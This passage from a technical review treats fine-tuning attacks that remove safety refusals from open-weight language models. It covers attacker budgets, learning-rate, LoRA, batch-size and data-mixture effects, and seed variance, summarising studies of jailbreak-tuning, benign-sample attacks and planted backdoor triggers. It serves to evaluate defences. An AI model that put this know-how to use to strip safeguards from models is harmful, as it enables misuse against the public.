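
A definition of the permitted attacker starts with the tools they may use. The RepNoise and TAR papers covered only fine-tuning, but someone with the weights can also delete some of them or change the model's internal activations as it runs. Qi and colleagues ask defenders to state which tools are in scope and then to search the whole range of attacks those tools allow. By this standard, if LoRA adapters are in scope and the defence fails against them, it has failed even if it withstands full fine-tuning.

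The evaluator also has to decide which resource limits the attacker. *Immunization* assumes an attacker with enough harmful data and limits only the training steps. The number of examples doesn't constrain that attacker, so a flip count in examples is better read as a measure of how resistant the behaviour is to change. Data can be the limiting resource on a company's fine-tuning service, where each harmful example adds to the risk that a filter will catch the upload.

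The number of training examples is also a poor guide to how much an attack costs. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on one dataset and $17.42 on another with the same number of examples, because the first had longer texts. A fine-tuning service can also limit an attacker's attempts by flagging the account. OpenAI flagged theirs partway through their tests, almost certainly because of test prompts about political persuasion. Someone training downloaded weights has no such account to flag and needs only computing time for each attempt.

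These choices can change whether a defence counts as successful. Hossain and colleagues tested a weak attacker, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, as well as their full one. With settings tuned against the weak attack, a defence called Booster cut that attack's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The full LoRA attack still scored at least 0.82 against every defence in the comparison. With a threshold of 0.5, Booster on Qwen3-8B would correctly count as a success against the weak attacker and a failure against the full one.

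### Burglary ratings as a model

Makers of safes have long had to make claims of this kind. Qi and colleagues hold up the TL-15 rating as an example, in which the 15 minutes include only the time a tool is on the safe. Buyers could easily miss that the TL-15 test in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) covers attacks on the door and front face, and that only a separate class, TL-15X6, covers the body as well. Testing a defence only against full fine-tuning is much like testing a safe only at the front, because other kinds of attack remain untested.

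The European standard *EN 1143-1* (2012), since replaced by a newer edition, puts different tools on a common scale. Each tool has a coefficient, which is higher if the tool makes noise or smoke that might attract attention, and a basic value for the difficulty of obtaining, carrying and using it. An attack's score is the minutes of use times the coefficient, plus the basic value. Four minutes with a tool of coefficient 5 and basic value 10 would score 30 units. The standard states its threshold along with its budget, with separate requirements for partial and complete access, which are 50 and 80 units in grade II.

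The testers get every advantage within that budget. They study the technical drawings, may carry out exploratory tests, and must choose the tools and plan they think will give the lowest result. A fine-tuning evaluator would likewise know how the defence works, practise on it, and then report the successful attack with the smallest attack budget. The evaluator would leave the practice out of the flip count and report it separately as the search budget.

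A fifteen-minute limit makes sense for a safe because a burglar has to finish before anyone comes, but nobody interrupts a person training a model at home. Unlike a burglar, who has opened only one safe, a successful attacker can also copy the modified weights for everyone else. A limit of 500 steps or 100 examples therefore needs its own justification, such as what the compute would cost.

### Worst case or typical user

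Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users who might remove safeguards by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns anyone trying to remove them. When a model's weights are open and the potential harms are severe, the argument for considering the worst case is strong, because one successful attack may be enough and later attackers can reuse a published recipe instead of searching for their own.

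A worst-case count is always provisional, since a wider search may lower it. A worst-case score can also hide differences between models. In *TamperBench*, the most effective attack on each undefended model of 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A Llama model with a defence called CRL scored 0.85 on average after malicious attacks, the same as without it. After fine-tuning on harmless text, the defended model scored 0.26 and the undefended model 0.35. An evaluator who looked only at malicious attacks would have missed whatever protection CRL gives to ordinary users, the people Fraser and colleagues worry about most. Flip counts may separate models better than scores at a large budget, since two models that are both broken by 1,350 examples could respond differently to 20.

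Evaluators can define the typical user to suit themselves. Gentle settings produce large counts and are easy to call typical. Evaluators need evidence that the settings are typical, such as the defaults of popular training software or records of what customers of a fine-tuning service choose.

The choice of q also depends on the attacker. A q of 20% might be justified for someone who can make five runs and needs only one to work, while a q of 50% or more is easier to defend for a customer who trains once. If the behaviour is refusing to help with weapons and the weights are public, the worst case within a stated budget should decide whether the safeguard is good enough. For a company adapting a cautious model to answer customers' questions, the typical user's count is a better guide to whether the model will stay cautious.

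## How learning rate, batch size, adapter and optimizer change the number of examples

After settling the threshold, the utility limit and the permitted attacker, an evaluator still has to choose the training settings, which can greatly change the flip count. A simple model of training shows how the same weights could flip at 800 examples in one laboratory and at 32 in another.

### A distance heuristic

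Most fine-tuning attacks use AdamW, a variant of an optimizer called Adam. For each weight, Adam tracks a running average of recent gradients, m, and a running average of their squares, v. Each step then moves the weight by about

η × m ÷ √v

in the direction that lowers the error, where η is the learning rate. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, m equals the gradient and √v equals its size, so the weight moves by η whether the gradient is large or small. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of adapter training by an AI company, uses the same approximation. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, simplify Adam further, to a rule that uses only the gradient's sign.

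Suppose a behaviour flips once each weight has moved some fixed distance D in the right direction. The number of steps times the learning rate must then reach D, and since steps equal epochs times distinct examples divided by effective batch size,

distinct examples ≈ D × effective batch size ÷ (learning rate × epochs)

The table applies this formula to a behaviour that flips at a distance of 0.001.

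| Learning rate | Effective batch size | Epochs | Steps | Distinct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 16 | 1 | 50 | 800 |
| 0.00002 | 4 | 1 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.0001 | 16 | 1 | 10 | 160 |
| 0.0001 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 32 |

Raising the learning rate fivefold cuts the number of distinct examples from 800 to 160, and then going through the data five times cuts it to 32. The last attack still processes 160 examples in total, but a headline count of distinct examples would make the model look 25 times less resistant than the first row does.

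When the learning rate changes during a run, the calculation uses the sum of the rates at all the steps. Hugging Face's default schedule lowers the rate linearly, so ten steps add up to only 5.5 times the full rate. Covering the same distance as ten steps at a constant rate takes 19 steps, which would raise the count in the third row from 160 to about 304.

The two well-known attacks of 2023 differed tenfold in their number of distinct examples, but the heuristic gives them about the same distance. Qi and colleagues took 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, and the *Shadow Alignment* attack took roughly 25 steps at 0.00001. If the rates stayed constant, both distances are about 0.00025. The attacks' measures of success differed, so the match may be partly luck.

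### Where the heuristic fails

The formula sets no upper limit on the learning rate, but in practice a rate that is too high makes training steps overshoot, so the error rises and the model may end up producing nonsense. In one common LoRA setup that Chen and colleagues tested, the best learning rate was only slightly below the rates at which training diverged. An evaluator who tries only one high rate in that setup could record a failed attack when a slightly lower rate would have succeeded.

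The formula also treats a repeated example as equivalent to a new one. Taken literally, it implies that one example repeated for ten steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 would have the same effect as the 160 in the table. A model trained that way would probably memorise the one answer without becoming more compliant in general. Ten examples were enough to undo many of Llama's refusals, so the minimum number can be small, but the formula can't be used to find it.

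Steps can also cancel each other out. Different batches push a weight in different directions, which makes the average gradient m small compared with √v. If μ is the average gradient, σ is its spread across single examples and B is the batch size, the average progress per step is roughly

η × μ ÷ √(μ² + σ²/B)

With large batches, the spread hardly matters and each step makes progress of nearly η, as the heuristic assumes. With small batches, the spread dominates and progress per step grows with the square root of B, so cutting the batch from 16 to 4 would halve the number of examples instead of quartering it. The learning rate has the same effect in both cases, which is one reason to trust the heuristic more for learning rates than for batch sizes.

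Finally, the distance to a flip depends on the direction in which the weights move. In *AsFT*, a paper on a defence that restricts how fine-tuning can change the weights, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far they could push a model in two directions before it became unsafe. The first direction was the difference between the safety-trained model and the version without safety training, and the second came from fine-tuning on harmful data. Llama-2 could be pushed 13 times as far in the first direction as in the second. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. D therefore depends on both the model and the training data, and it can differ greatly between two datasets of equal size.

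### The Jailbreak-Tuning grid

Murphy and colleagues varied the number of harmful examples, the learning rate and the number of epochs together. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 10, 25, 50 or 100 were harmful. They used five learning rates and scored the model after each of five epochs, which gives 100 combinations for each attack on each model.

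The four attacks differed in their harmful examples. One used plain harmful questions and answers. Another added a fixed trigger phrase with no obvious connection to safety, and two added jailbreak text, which is designed to keep a model from refusing. Baseline training used only harmless examples.

More harmful examples, higher learning rates and more epochs all tended to make the models more harmful. Every attack had little effect when all three were low and reached about the same maximum harmfulness when all three were high. The attacks differed only between these extremes, where the two with jailbreak text made the models most harmful. For example, when the share of harmful examples was small, these two attacks made Llama much more harmful than the plain examples did after one epoch at a learning rate of 0.0005.

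An evaluator comparing two models would probably have the same problem, because only the settings in between could show which model needs more examples.

The grid supports the heuristic on learning rates and epochs, but it also shows that the heuristic needs to account for how many examples are harmful. Every run had 5,000 examples, so runs at the same settings took the same number of steps whether 10 or 100 of the examples were harmful. A formula based on total steps would predict no difference between them. The baseline is stronger evidence, because models trained on harmless data kept low harmfulness scores at all the learning rates and epochs. The heuristic should therefore count only the movement caused by the harmful examples.

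In smaller experiments on GPT-4, the content of the examples mattered more than extra epochs. With harmful examples making up 0.5% of the data, GPT-4 refused these shares of harmful requests:

| Harmful examples | 3 epochs | 4 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| With a trigger phrase | 67.9% | 69.2% | 68.6% |
| With jailbreak text | 52.1% | 40.7% | 48.1% |
| With a note asking for ordinary, neutral answers | 39.2% | 26.4% | 30.8% |

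Increasing training from three epochs to five changed refusals by at most nine points, and the change was not steady. Replacing plain examples with the neutral-answer version lowered refusals by more than 55 points after every epoch shown.

The GPT-4 results also fit the pattern of a gap that opens and then closes. With no harmful examples, models trained for the jailbreak attack and the plain attack differed by at most 0.01 on the 0-to-1 harmfulness score. With 2% harmful examples, the gap was 0.51 after three epochs, 0.24 after four and 0.27 after five. The plain attack may have been catching up by then, but differences between single runs could also explain some of the change.

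### When more data does less

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found a case where adding examples at a fixed number of epochs didn't strengthen an attack, although the heuristic implies that it always would. They searched two sets of ordinary instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, for the harmless examples that would most weaken a model's refusals.

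Guan and colleagues rank each example by the size of the gradient it produces, on the theory that examples with large gradients are unusual for a safety-trained model. Ranking by gradient alone mostly picked examples with very short answers. Training on these examples weakened the model's refusals but also taught it to reply in a word or two, so they adjusted the ranking to favour longer answers. They then fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-ranked examples for five epochs. The table gives average scores over three runs, on the same 330 requests and 1-to-5 scale that Qi and colleagues used in 2023.

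| Training data | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples from Dolly | 1.21 |
| All of Dolly, about 14,600 examples | 1.61 |
| 100 selected examples from Dolly | 3.71 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.55 |

Fine-tuning on 100 selected examples did far more damage than fine-tuning on the full dataset they came from. The standard deviations for the two sets of 100 from Dolly were about 0.1, so the difference between the sets is unlikely to be due to chance.

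When Guan and colleagues varied the number of selected examples, harmfulness peaked at around 50 to 100 examples and then declined. They suggest that larger sets contained more material unrelated to harmfulness. They added examples in order of rank, so each increase brought in weaker ones. The decline therefore doesn't show that adding examples of equal quality would weaken an attack, and an evaluator who draws random examples from a uniformly harmful dataset might not see a decline at all.

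If harmfulness can fall as the dataset grows, a failed attack with 500 examples doesn't rule out a successful one with 50, so the evaluator has to test smaller datasets as well.

Harmfulness also rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005. This fits the heuristic, since a faster rate adds little once the model has already turned harmful. It also means that the same 100 examples could meet or miss a threshold depending on whether the evaluator chose a rate above or below 0.00005. Guan and colleagues suggest low learning rates as a simple protection for customers who fine-tune models, but attackers have no reason to choose low rates.

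A higher learning rate can also make a model safer if the training data reduce harmfulness. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues took a model already trained on the selected examples and trained it again on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. Its harmfulness score was 3.39 when this second round used a learning rate of 0.000005, and 2.78 when it used 0.00002. A model trained only on the clinical data scored 1.31.

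### Harmful examples in a mixture

Many attacks mix harmful examples with harmless ones, either to hide them from a filter or to imitate a careless customer. Plain fine-tuning results in the *AsFT* paper show how much the mixture can matter. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with a rank-8 LoRA adapter for ten epochs, at a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 8. The harmless examples taught the model to classify news articles. The step counts below assume a single device.

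| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Harmful share | Steps | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 10% | 625 | 12.4% |
| 50 | 950 | 5% | 1,250 | 16.4% |
| 100 | 900 | 10% | 1,250 | 17.6% |
| 150 | 850 | 15% | 1,250 | 24.4% |
| 150 | 1,350 | 10% | 1,875 | 14.8% |
| 200 | 800 | 20% | 1,250 | 46.8% |
| 200 | 1,800 | 10% | 2,500 | 16.8% |
| 250 | 2,250 | 10% | 3,125 | 12.4% |

Fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples made 46.8% of answers unsafe when they were mixed with 800 harmless ones, but only 16.8% when they were mixed with 1,800. Both runs used each harmful example the same number of times, and the second took twice as many steps. With the harmful share held at 10%, increasing the number of harmful examples from 50 to 250 had no clear effect.

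In these runs, the harmful share predicted the outcome better than the number of harmful examples or the number of steps. This is possibly because the news examples kept pushing the model back towards short, harmless labels, so extra training strengthened both the harmful and harmless behavior equally. The table has only one result per setting, and in its first two rows a smaller harmful share did slightly more damage, so differences of a few points probably mean little. The jump to 46.8% is much less likely to be due to chance.

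The type of harmless data also affects how often the model gives unsafe answers. In the default mixture of 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, Llama gave unsafe answers 17.6% of the time when the rest were news articles and 56.0% when they were school maths problems. Evaluators should therefore report the number and type of harmless examples with any flip count for a mixed dataset.

### Adapter rank and scaling

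Besides the learning rate, LoRA has two settings, the adapter's rank r and a constant α. Standard LoRA multiplies the product BA by α/r before adding it to the original weights. A variant, rank-stabilised LoRA, divides α by the square root of r instead. Dividing α this way keeps larger adapters from changing the model too abruptly, but it makes it easy to compare ranks incorrectly.

Suppose one evaluator uses rank 1 with α = 256 and another uses rank 32 with α = 64. In the standard form, their multipliers are 256 and 2, which differ by a factor of 128. If the rank-1 adapter flips the model with fewer examples, the cause could be the multiplier rather than the rank.

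The real gap at the start of training is smaller than 128, for a reason explained in *LoRA Without Regret*. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, and the first step should change each of them by the same amount on average. A rank-32 adapter has 32 pieces pushing the same way, which makes up for much of its smaller multiplier. Multiplying the multiplier by the rank gives a rough measure of how far each adapter moves the model at first, if the learning rate is the same:

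| Adapter | Multiplier, standard form | Early movement | Multiplier, rank-stabilised form | Early movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, α = 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Rank 32, α = 64 | 2 | 64 | 11.3 | 362 |

In the standard form, the rank-1 adapter moves the model about four times as far as the rank-32 adapter. In the rank-stabilised form, the rank-32 adapter moves it 1.4 times as far as the rank-1 adapter. If a paper gives the rank and α but not the form, readers can't tell which applies, and the two forms differ by a factor of almost six for the rank-32 adapter.

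Raising the constant α can also act like raising the learning rate. B starts at zero, so at first only the changes in B affect the model, and doubling α has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Later the changes in A also matter, and the two settings are no longer interchangeable. In an attack that lasts a few dozen steps, the product of α and the learning rate is probably more informative than either number alone.

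Once the multiplier is controlled, rank should matter little in a small attack. Thinking Machines found that low-rank adapters did worse than full fine-tuning only when the training data exceeded what the adapters could store. A rough calculation puts a small attack far below that limit. At the company's estimate of about one bit per token, one hundred answers of 200 tokens each contain about 20,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable numbers.

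Chen and colleagues worked out how the best learning rate should change with rank, and checked the results by training Llama-3.2-1B and other models at many rates. With the usual starting values, where A is random and B is zero, the pattern depends on the multiplier:

| Multiplier | Best learning rate as rank rises | Effect of quadrupling the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Falls with the square root of rank | Halves |
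| Proportional to 1/√r | Falls with the fourth root of rank | Falls by about 30% |
| Proportional to 1/r | Stays about the same | No change |

Hossain and colleagues set α to twice the rank in *TamperBench*, which keeps the multiplier at 2. By Chen and colleagues' rule, the best learning rate for the *TamperBench* rank-64 adapters would be a little over a third of the best rate for the rank-8 adapters. The *TamperBench* search can adjust for this because it varies the learning rate along with the rank, but a study that compared the same ranks at one fixed learning rate could not.

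The choice of layers can matter more than the rank. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention layers alone, which move information between tokens, learned more slowly than adapters on the MLP layers, the other main type, even when the attention adapters had slightly more trainable parameters (250 million against 240 million). An attack that adapts only the attention layers may therefore need more examples than one that adapts the MLP layers. The LoRA attacks in *TamperBench* adapt both types.

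### LoRA against full fine-tuning

LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained 14 Llama and Qwen models with both methods and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. For runs of under about 100 steps, the company suggests a factor of around 15, though it calls the evidence for this anecdotal. Short runs need a higher rate because the adapter's B matrix starts at zero and has to grow before the adapter has much effect.

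Most fine-tuning attacks with small datasets are short runs. Suppose an evaluator finds that full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00002 flips a model with 800 examples, then tries LoRA at the same rate. If the distance heuristic holds, LoRA could appear to need ten times as many examples or more. The evaluator might conclude that the model resists adapters, even though LoRA might have flipped it with about 800 examples at its own best learning rate.

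Published attacks use widely different learning rates. Guan and colleagues used 0.002 when they attacked larger Llama models with LoRA, 40 times the 0.00005 used in the *AsFT* experiments. They used 0.00005 for full fine-tuning, so by the tenfold rule it is low for an adapter. That may partly explain why 100 harmful examples, repeated ten times, made so few answers unsafe in *AsFT*.

The difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA mostly disappears once each has a suitable learning rate. Hossain and colleagues gave both methods 40 trials per model, with learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. The best full fine-tuning attacks averaged 0.82 on StrongREJECT, and the best LoRA attacks averaged 0.81. However, most models came close to the maximum with 1,350 examples, so the two methods might still differ with a smaller dataset.

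Chen and colleagues also found that LoRA's best learning rate is about the same as that of full fine-tuning if B starts with random values, A starts at zero, and the multiplier is 1. An evaluator could then search for a good rate with LoRA, which takes less compute, and use it for the full fine-tuning attack. The evidence so far comes from ordinary tasks, and the learning rate that gives the lowest training loss isn't necessarily the one that changes a model's behaviour most.

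### Batch size

The evidence on batch size is conflicting. Guan and colleagues trained on 100 selected examples with batch sizes of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, and harmfulness tended to peak between 10 and 20. With five epochs, a batch size of 2 gives 250 steps and a batch size of 20 gives 25. Under the heuristic, a batch size of 2 should move the weights ten times as far as a batch size of 20 at the same learning rate, and should do the most damage.

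Noisy gradients could explain part of the shortfall, since many of the 250 small steps would cancel out. The longer run may also have overfitted to the 100 examples or damaged the model, which would lower a score that depends on useful answers. Measuring general ability at each batch size would help separate these explanations.

In a second experiment, the same team mixed the selected examples into a larger set of 2,000 from Dolly, where they made up as little as 1% of the data, and trained for one epoch. This time smaller batches made the model substantially more harmful, as the heuristic predicts. The two results are compatible if smaller batches help an attack that is still too weak but stop helping once it has had its full effect.

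Guan and colleagues worry that people with modest hardware face a higher risk because limited memory forces them to use small batches, though gradient accumulation can avoid this constraint. The batch sizes behind these results are uncertain because Guan and colleagues give some per device and had two GPUs, so a reported 20 could mean an effective batch size of 20 or 40.

Large batches seem to hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's disadvantage grew with batch size and that a higher rank didn't remove it. Both methods did best with smaller batches. This is unlikely to matter for an attack with 50 examples, because the batch can't be larger than the dataset, but it could make LoRA look weak in a test with thousands of examples.

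### Optimizers and a larger dataset

The distance heuristic applies only to Adam and similar optimizers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by the learning rate without rescaling it, so its steps shrink as the gradients do. A learning rate that suits AdamW can therefore be too small for SGD to change the weights much.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether other optimizers could make a stronger attack. They ran three searches of 70 trials each, all using LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

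| Search | Harmful examples | Optimizers | Best StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 64 | AdamW | About 0.63 |
| More optimizers | 64 | AdamW, SGD or AdaFactor | About the same |
| More data | 3,000 | AdamW | About 0.7 |

When the search could choose among AdamW, SGD and AdaFactor (a relative of Adam that uses less memory), its best attacks used AdamW. This makes AdamW a sensible default, but it is weaker evidence that the other two are worse, because the 70 trials had to cover three optimizers instead of one, and SGD may need learning rates far above those that suit AdamW.

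The larger dataset had a visible effect, though a small one for 47 times as many examples. Repetition may explain why 64 examples worked so well. At *TamperBench*'s usual batch size of 16, a run of 1,024 steps would use each of 64 examples 256 times, but each of 3,000 examples only five or six times.

How much the extra data matter depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, both datasets flip the model, so the flip count is at most 64. With a threshold of 0.65, the attack fails with 64 examples and succeeds with 3,000, so the flip count could be anywhere above 64 and up to 3,000. Part of the difference between the best scores could also be luck, because each is the maximum of 70 noisy trials.

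### Which settings matter most

Thinking Machines writes in its guide to LoRA that the learning rate is usually the most important setting in machine-learning experiments, and the attack results are consistent with this. The learning rate can also change whether a defence appears to work. In the *AsFT* paper, Yang and colleagues tested two earlier defences, and both kept harmfulness low only within a narrow range of learning rates.

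The learning rate should be considered together with the number of steps, because the two multiply to determine how far the weights can move. In *TamperBench*'s search, the longest such distance is 64,000 times the shortest, with the same number of examples in the dataset.

For LoRA, α and the form of the multiplier are next in importance because they change the size of each step. The choice of layers comes after them. Rank and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning seem to matter much less once the learning rate suits them. Warm-up made little difference to the distance in most of these experiments but determined the outcome against TAR, so the order of importance can be different for a defended model.

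The choice of examples can matter more than all the training settings. In Guan and colleagues' tests, two sets of 100 harmless examples from the same source produced scores of 1.21 and 3.71. An evaluator who tunes the learning rate carefully but uses weak examples will still overestimate how many examples an attack needs.

Much of the evidence for this ranking is indirect. The work on adapters and learning rates mostly measured loss on ordinary tasks, and the optimizer comparison covers only one model. The attack experiments measured harmfulness at a few dataset sizes, so they show which settings make an attack stronger but not how much each setting lowers the flip count.

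The effect of batch size is the least certain, because Guan and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed, so every change in batch size also changed the number of steps. A cleaner test would hold the learning rate and the number of steps constant, for example by training for 50 steps with batch sizes of 4, 16 and 64 on 200, 800 and 3,200 distinct examples. If all three runs flipped the model equally well, the extra examples in the larger batches would have added nothing, and the smallest batch size would give the lowest example count.

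## Repeating the attack over random seeds

Randomness affects a fine-tuning run even when every training setting is fixed. RepNoise and TAR both withstood attacks under one data order, but the same attacks succeeded under others. A single run per configuration can therefore mislead, and repeated runs help only if the evaluator knows which sources of randomness they vary.

### What a seed controls

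In a LoRA attack, the seed usually sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the adapter's A matrix. It can also determine which examples the evaluator draws from a larger collection.

Papers use "seed" to cover different combinations of random choices. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), which fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, the seed set the A matrix and the data order. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the safety-training seed set only the data order. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) used one seed for the draw of examples, the adapter and the data order, so its results also depend on which examples were drawn. To find out which of these choices matters most, an evaluator can give each its own seed and vary one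 seed at a time.

Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same model. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow as training continues. Chang and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion weights two more times from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. The jailbreak prompts that worked on the new copies matched those that worked on the original only slightly better than if the seed had been different. These differences have far less time to grow in a 25-step attack, but repeating one run with the same seed is a quick way to check for them.

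### Three sources of spread

Results can differ between repeats because of randomness in the attack run, in sampling answers from the attacked model, or in training the target model before the attack.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured only the variation that comes from sampling answers. Larsen gave four models 876 harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Even at zero temperature, 5% to 12% received more than one, which Larsen attributes to rounding on the GPU and an inconsistent judge.

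Many of these changes cancel out in an overall refusal rate, but the models were less consistent on requests they sometimes complied with. A model that has lost half its refusals may therefore give noisier scores than these models, whose refusals are intact.

Sampling more answers can't replace more attack runs. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on a safety-training method, acknowledges this limit. Retraining every model with several seeds would have cost too much, so the paper reports the spread over five sets of answers from one trained adapter, and warns that this doesn't substitute for retraining. If an evaluator makes R attack runs and scores each attacked model S times on the same prompts, the variance of the average score is

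σ²(run) ÷ R + σ²(answers) ÷ (R × S)

Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points between runs and 2 points between repeated scorings of one model. The mean score has a standard error of about 4.1 points if one run is scored five times, but only 2 points if five runs are scored once each.

Testing one released model doesn't require repeating its training, because its weights are fixed. To claim that a safety-training method produces resistant models, however, researchers have to train several. *HARC* (2026) did this with three seeds, and its Llama model's resistance to four attacks varied little. *DACE* (2026) also repeated its safety training with three seeds. Its main safety gains were ten to a hundred times larger than the spread across seeds, and it dismisses the smaller differences as noise. Neither set of repeated runs included fine-tuning attacks, where the spread could be larger.

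Chang and colleagues give the most detailed account of this source. They took base models pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three seeds per recipe, and gave each base model the same safety training with two further seeds. They tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The table shows how much of the variation in the models' overall failure rates came from each stage.

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
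|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Safety-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are wide, but even the order of the safety-training data measurably changed how often a model failed. It had much less effect on which prompts the model failed on. Failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a base model, 0.811 between models that shared only a recipe, and 0.779 between models from different recipes.

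Random seeds also affect how well an attack carries over to another copy of a model. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was still the best in 67% of cases when safety training was repeated with a new seed, but in only 27% when pretraining was. If fine-tuning attacks behave similarly, an attack tuned on one model may work less well on a retrained copy, making the copy look more resistant than it is.

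### How large the spread is

Fraser and colleagues trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs, harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. With a threshold of 0.8, whether this model had flipped would depend on the seed.

Part of that range comes from sampling, because the models generated these answers at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 prompts, sampling adds a standard deviation of up to 0.02, so five equally harmful models would typically differ by as much as 0.05 from lowest to highest. This range was also the widest of 20 such ranges, and sampling alone could make the widest of 20 about 0.08. The training seed may therefore have contributed less than the range suggests, but it had some effect, since the five models also differed at zero temperature.

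Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration with three seeds. The resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 Greek reasoning questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The researchers estimated the test's sampling error at 3.4 points either way and concluded that training variation was roughly twice as large. This sampling error comes from the choice of test questions, since the models always gave their most likely answer. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The 95% interval here is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the true ratio could be far from two.

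*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found a different ratio of training-run spread to resampling spread on competition maths. Three training runs had a spread of 0.3 points, while resampling answers from fixed models gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points. Together, the two papers suggest that no fixed ratio holds in general, though neither measured safety.

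Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) report the smallest spread in a refusal rate in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They edited models' weights to suppress refusal, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. Five repeats of one condition gave a standard deviation of 0.011, or about one answer in their set of 100 prompts. Their setup left little room for chance because they trained every weight instead of adding a randomly initialized adapter, and they chose the most likely token at each step when generating answers. With only five repeats, the true standard deviation could still be about 0.03.

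With very few prompts, a difference between runs can be almost meaningless. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained and tested the same configuration twice, and the refusal rate after the attack was 20% the first time and 40% the second, a difference of two answers on a ten-prompt test.

### Spread near the threshold

The effect of a seed should depend on how close the attack is to the threshold. Suppose changing the seed can have the same effect as adding or removing three training examples. If each extra example near the threshold raises the harmfulness score by 0.03, the seed can move the score by 0.09 in either direction. When the score is near its minimum or maximum, extra examples change it little, so the seed does too.

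The same is true when the outcome is whether or not a run flips the model. If a share p of runs succeed, the variance of this outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest when half succeed and zero when all or none do.

Lelle planted examples in a small classifier's training data so that a trigger phrase would make the classifier give the wrong answer. Lelle trained three models for each number of planted examples from 15 to 24, and the table shows the results for seven of those ten numbers.

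| Planted examples | Average success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.31 | 0.086 |
| 17 | 0.39 | 0.079 |
| 19 | 0.56 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.171 |
| 22 | 0.69 | 0.217 |
| 23 | 0.92 | 0.024 |
| 24 | 0.94 | 0.064 |

Single runs with 10 or fewer planted examples had almost no success. The spread is usually largest in the middle, as expected, but the row for 19 examples doesn't fit this pattern. With three runs per row, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one, so a single row is weak evidence. Lelle attributes the high spread to some draws of examples working better than others. That is plausible, but the same seed also set the adapter and the data order.

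*PoisonForge* (2026) shows a similar pattern. It varied which examples it drew and found a median standard error of 5.1 points across three draws. The cases it highlights as unusually variable had average success rates of 57% to 64% and standard deviations of 13 to 16 points.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on six models with 100 harmful examples and three seeds. No model refused more than 6% of requests with any seed. The paper also reports attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with its lower layers frozen, using mostly harmless data. The model refused 74% to 92% of requests when 5% of the data were harmful, and 8% to 14% when 15% were harmful.

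Some models have a much sharper transition than others. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) studied DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On the paper's logic test, the variance over five seeds peaked at one boundary setting. At that setting, Mistral-7B's variance was 27 to 2,259 times Llama-2-7B's, depending on the test. Five seeds could therefore be plenty for one model and far too few for another.

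Changing the seed can reverse the ranking of two defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) introduces the defence BECON and compares it with RepNoise. The scores below are the percentages of answers a classifier judged unsafe after an attack.

| Attack | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
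| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 |

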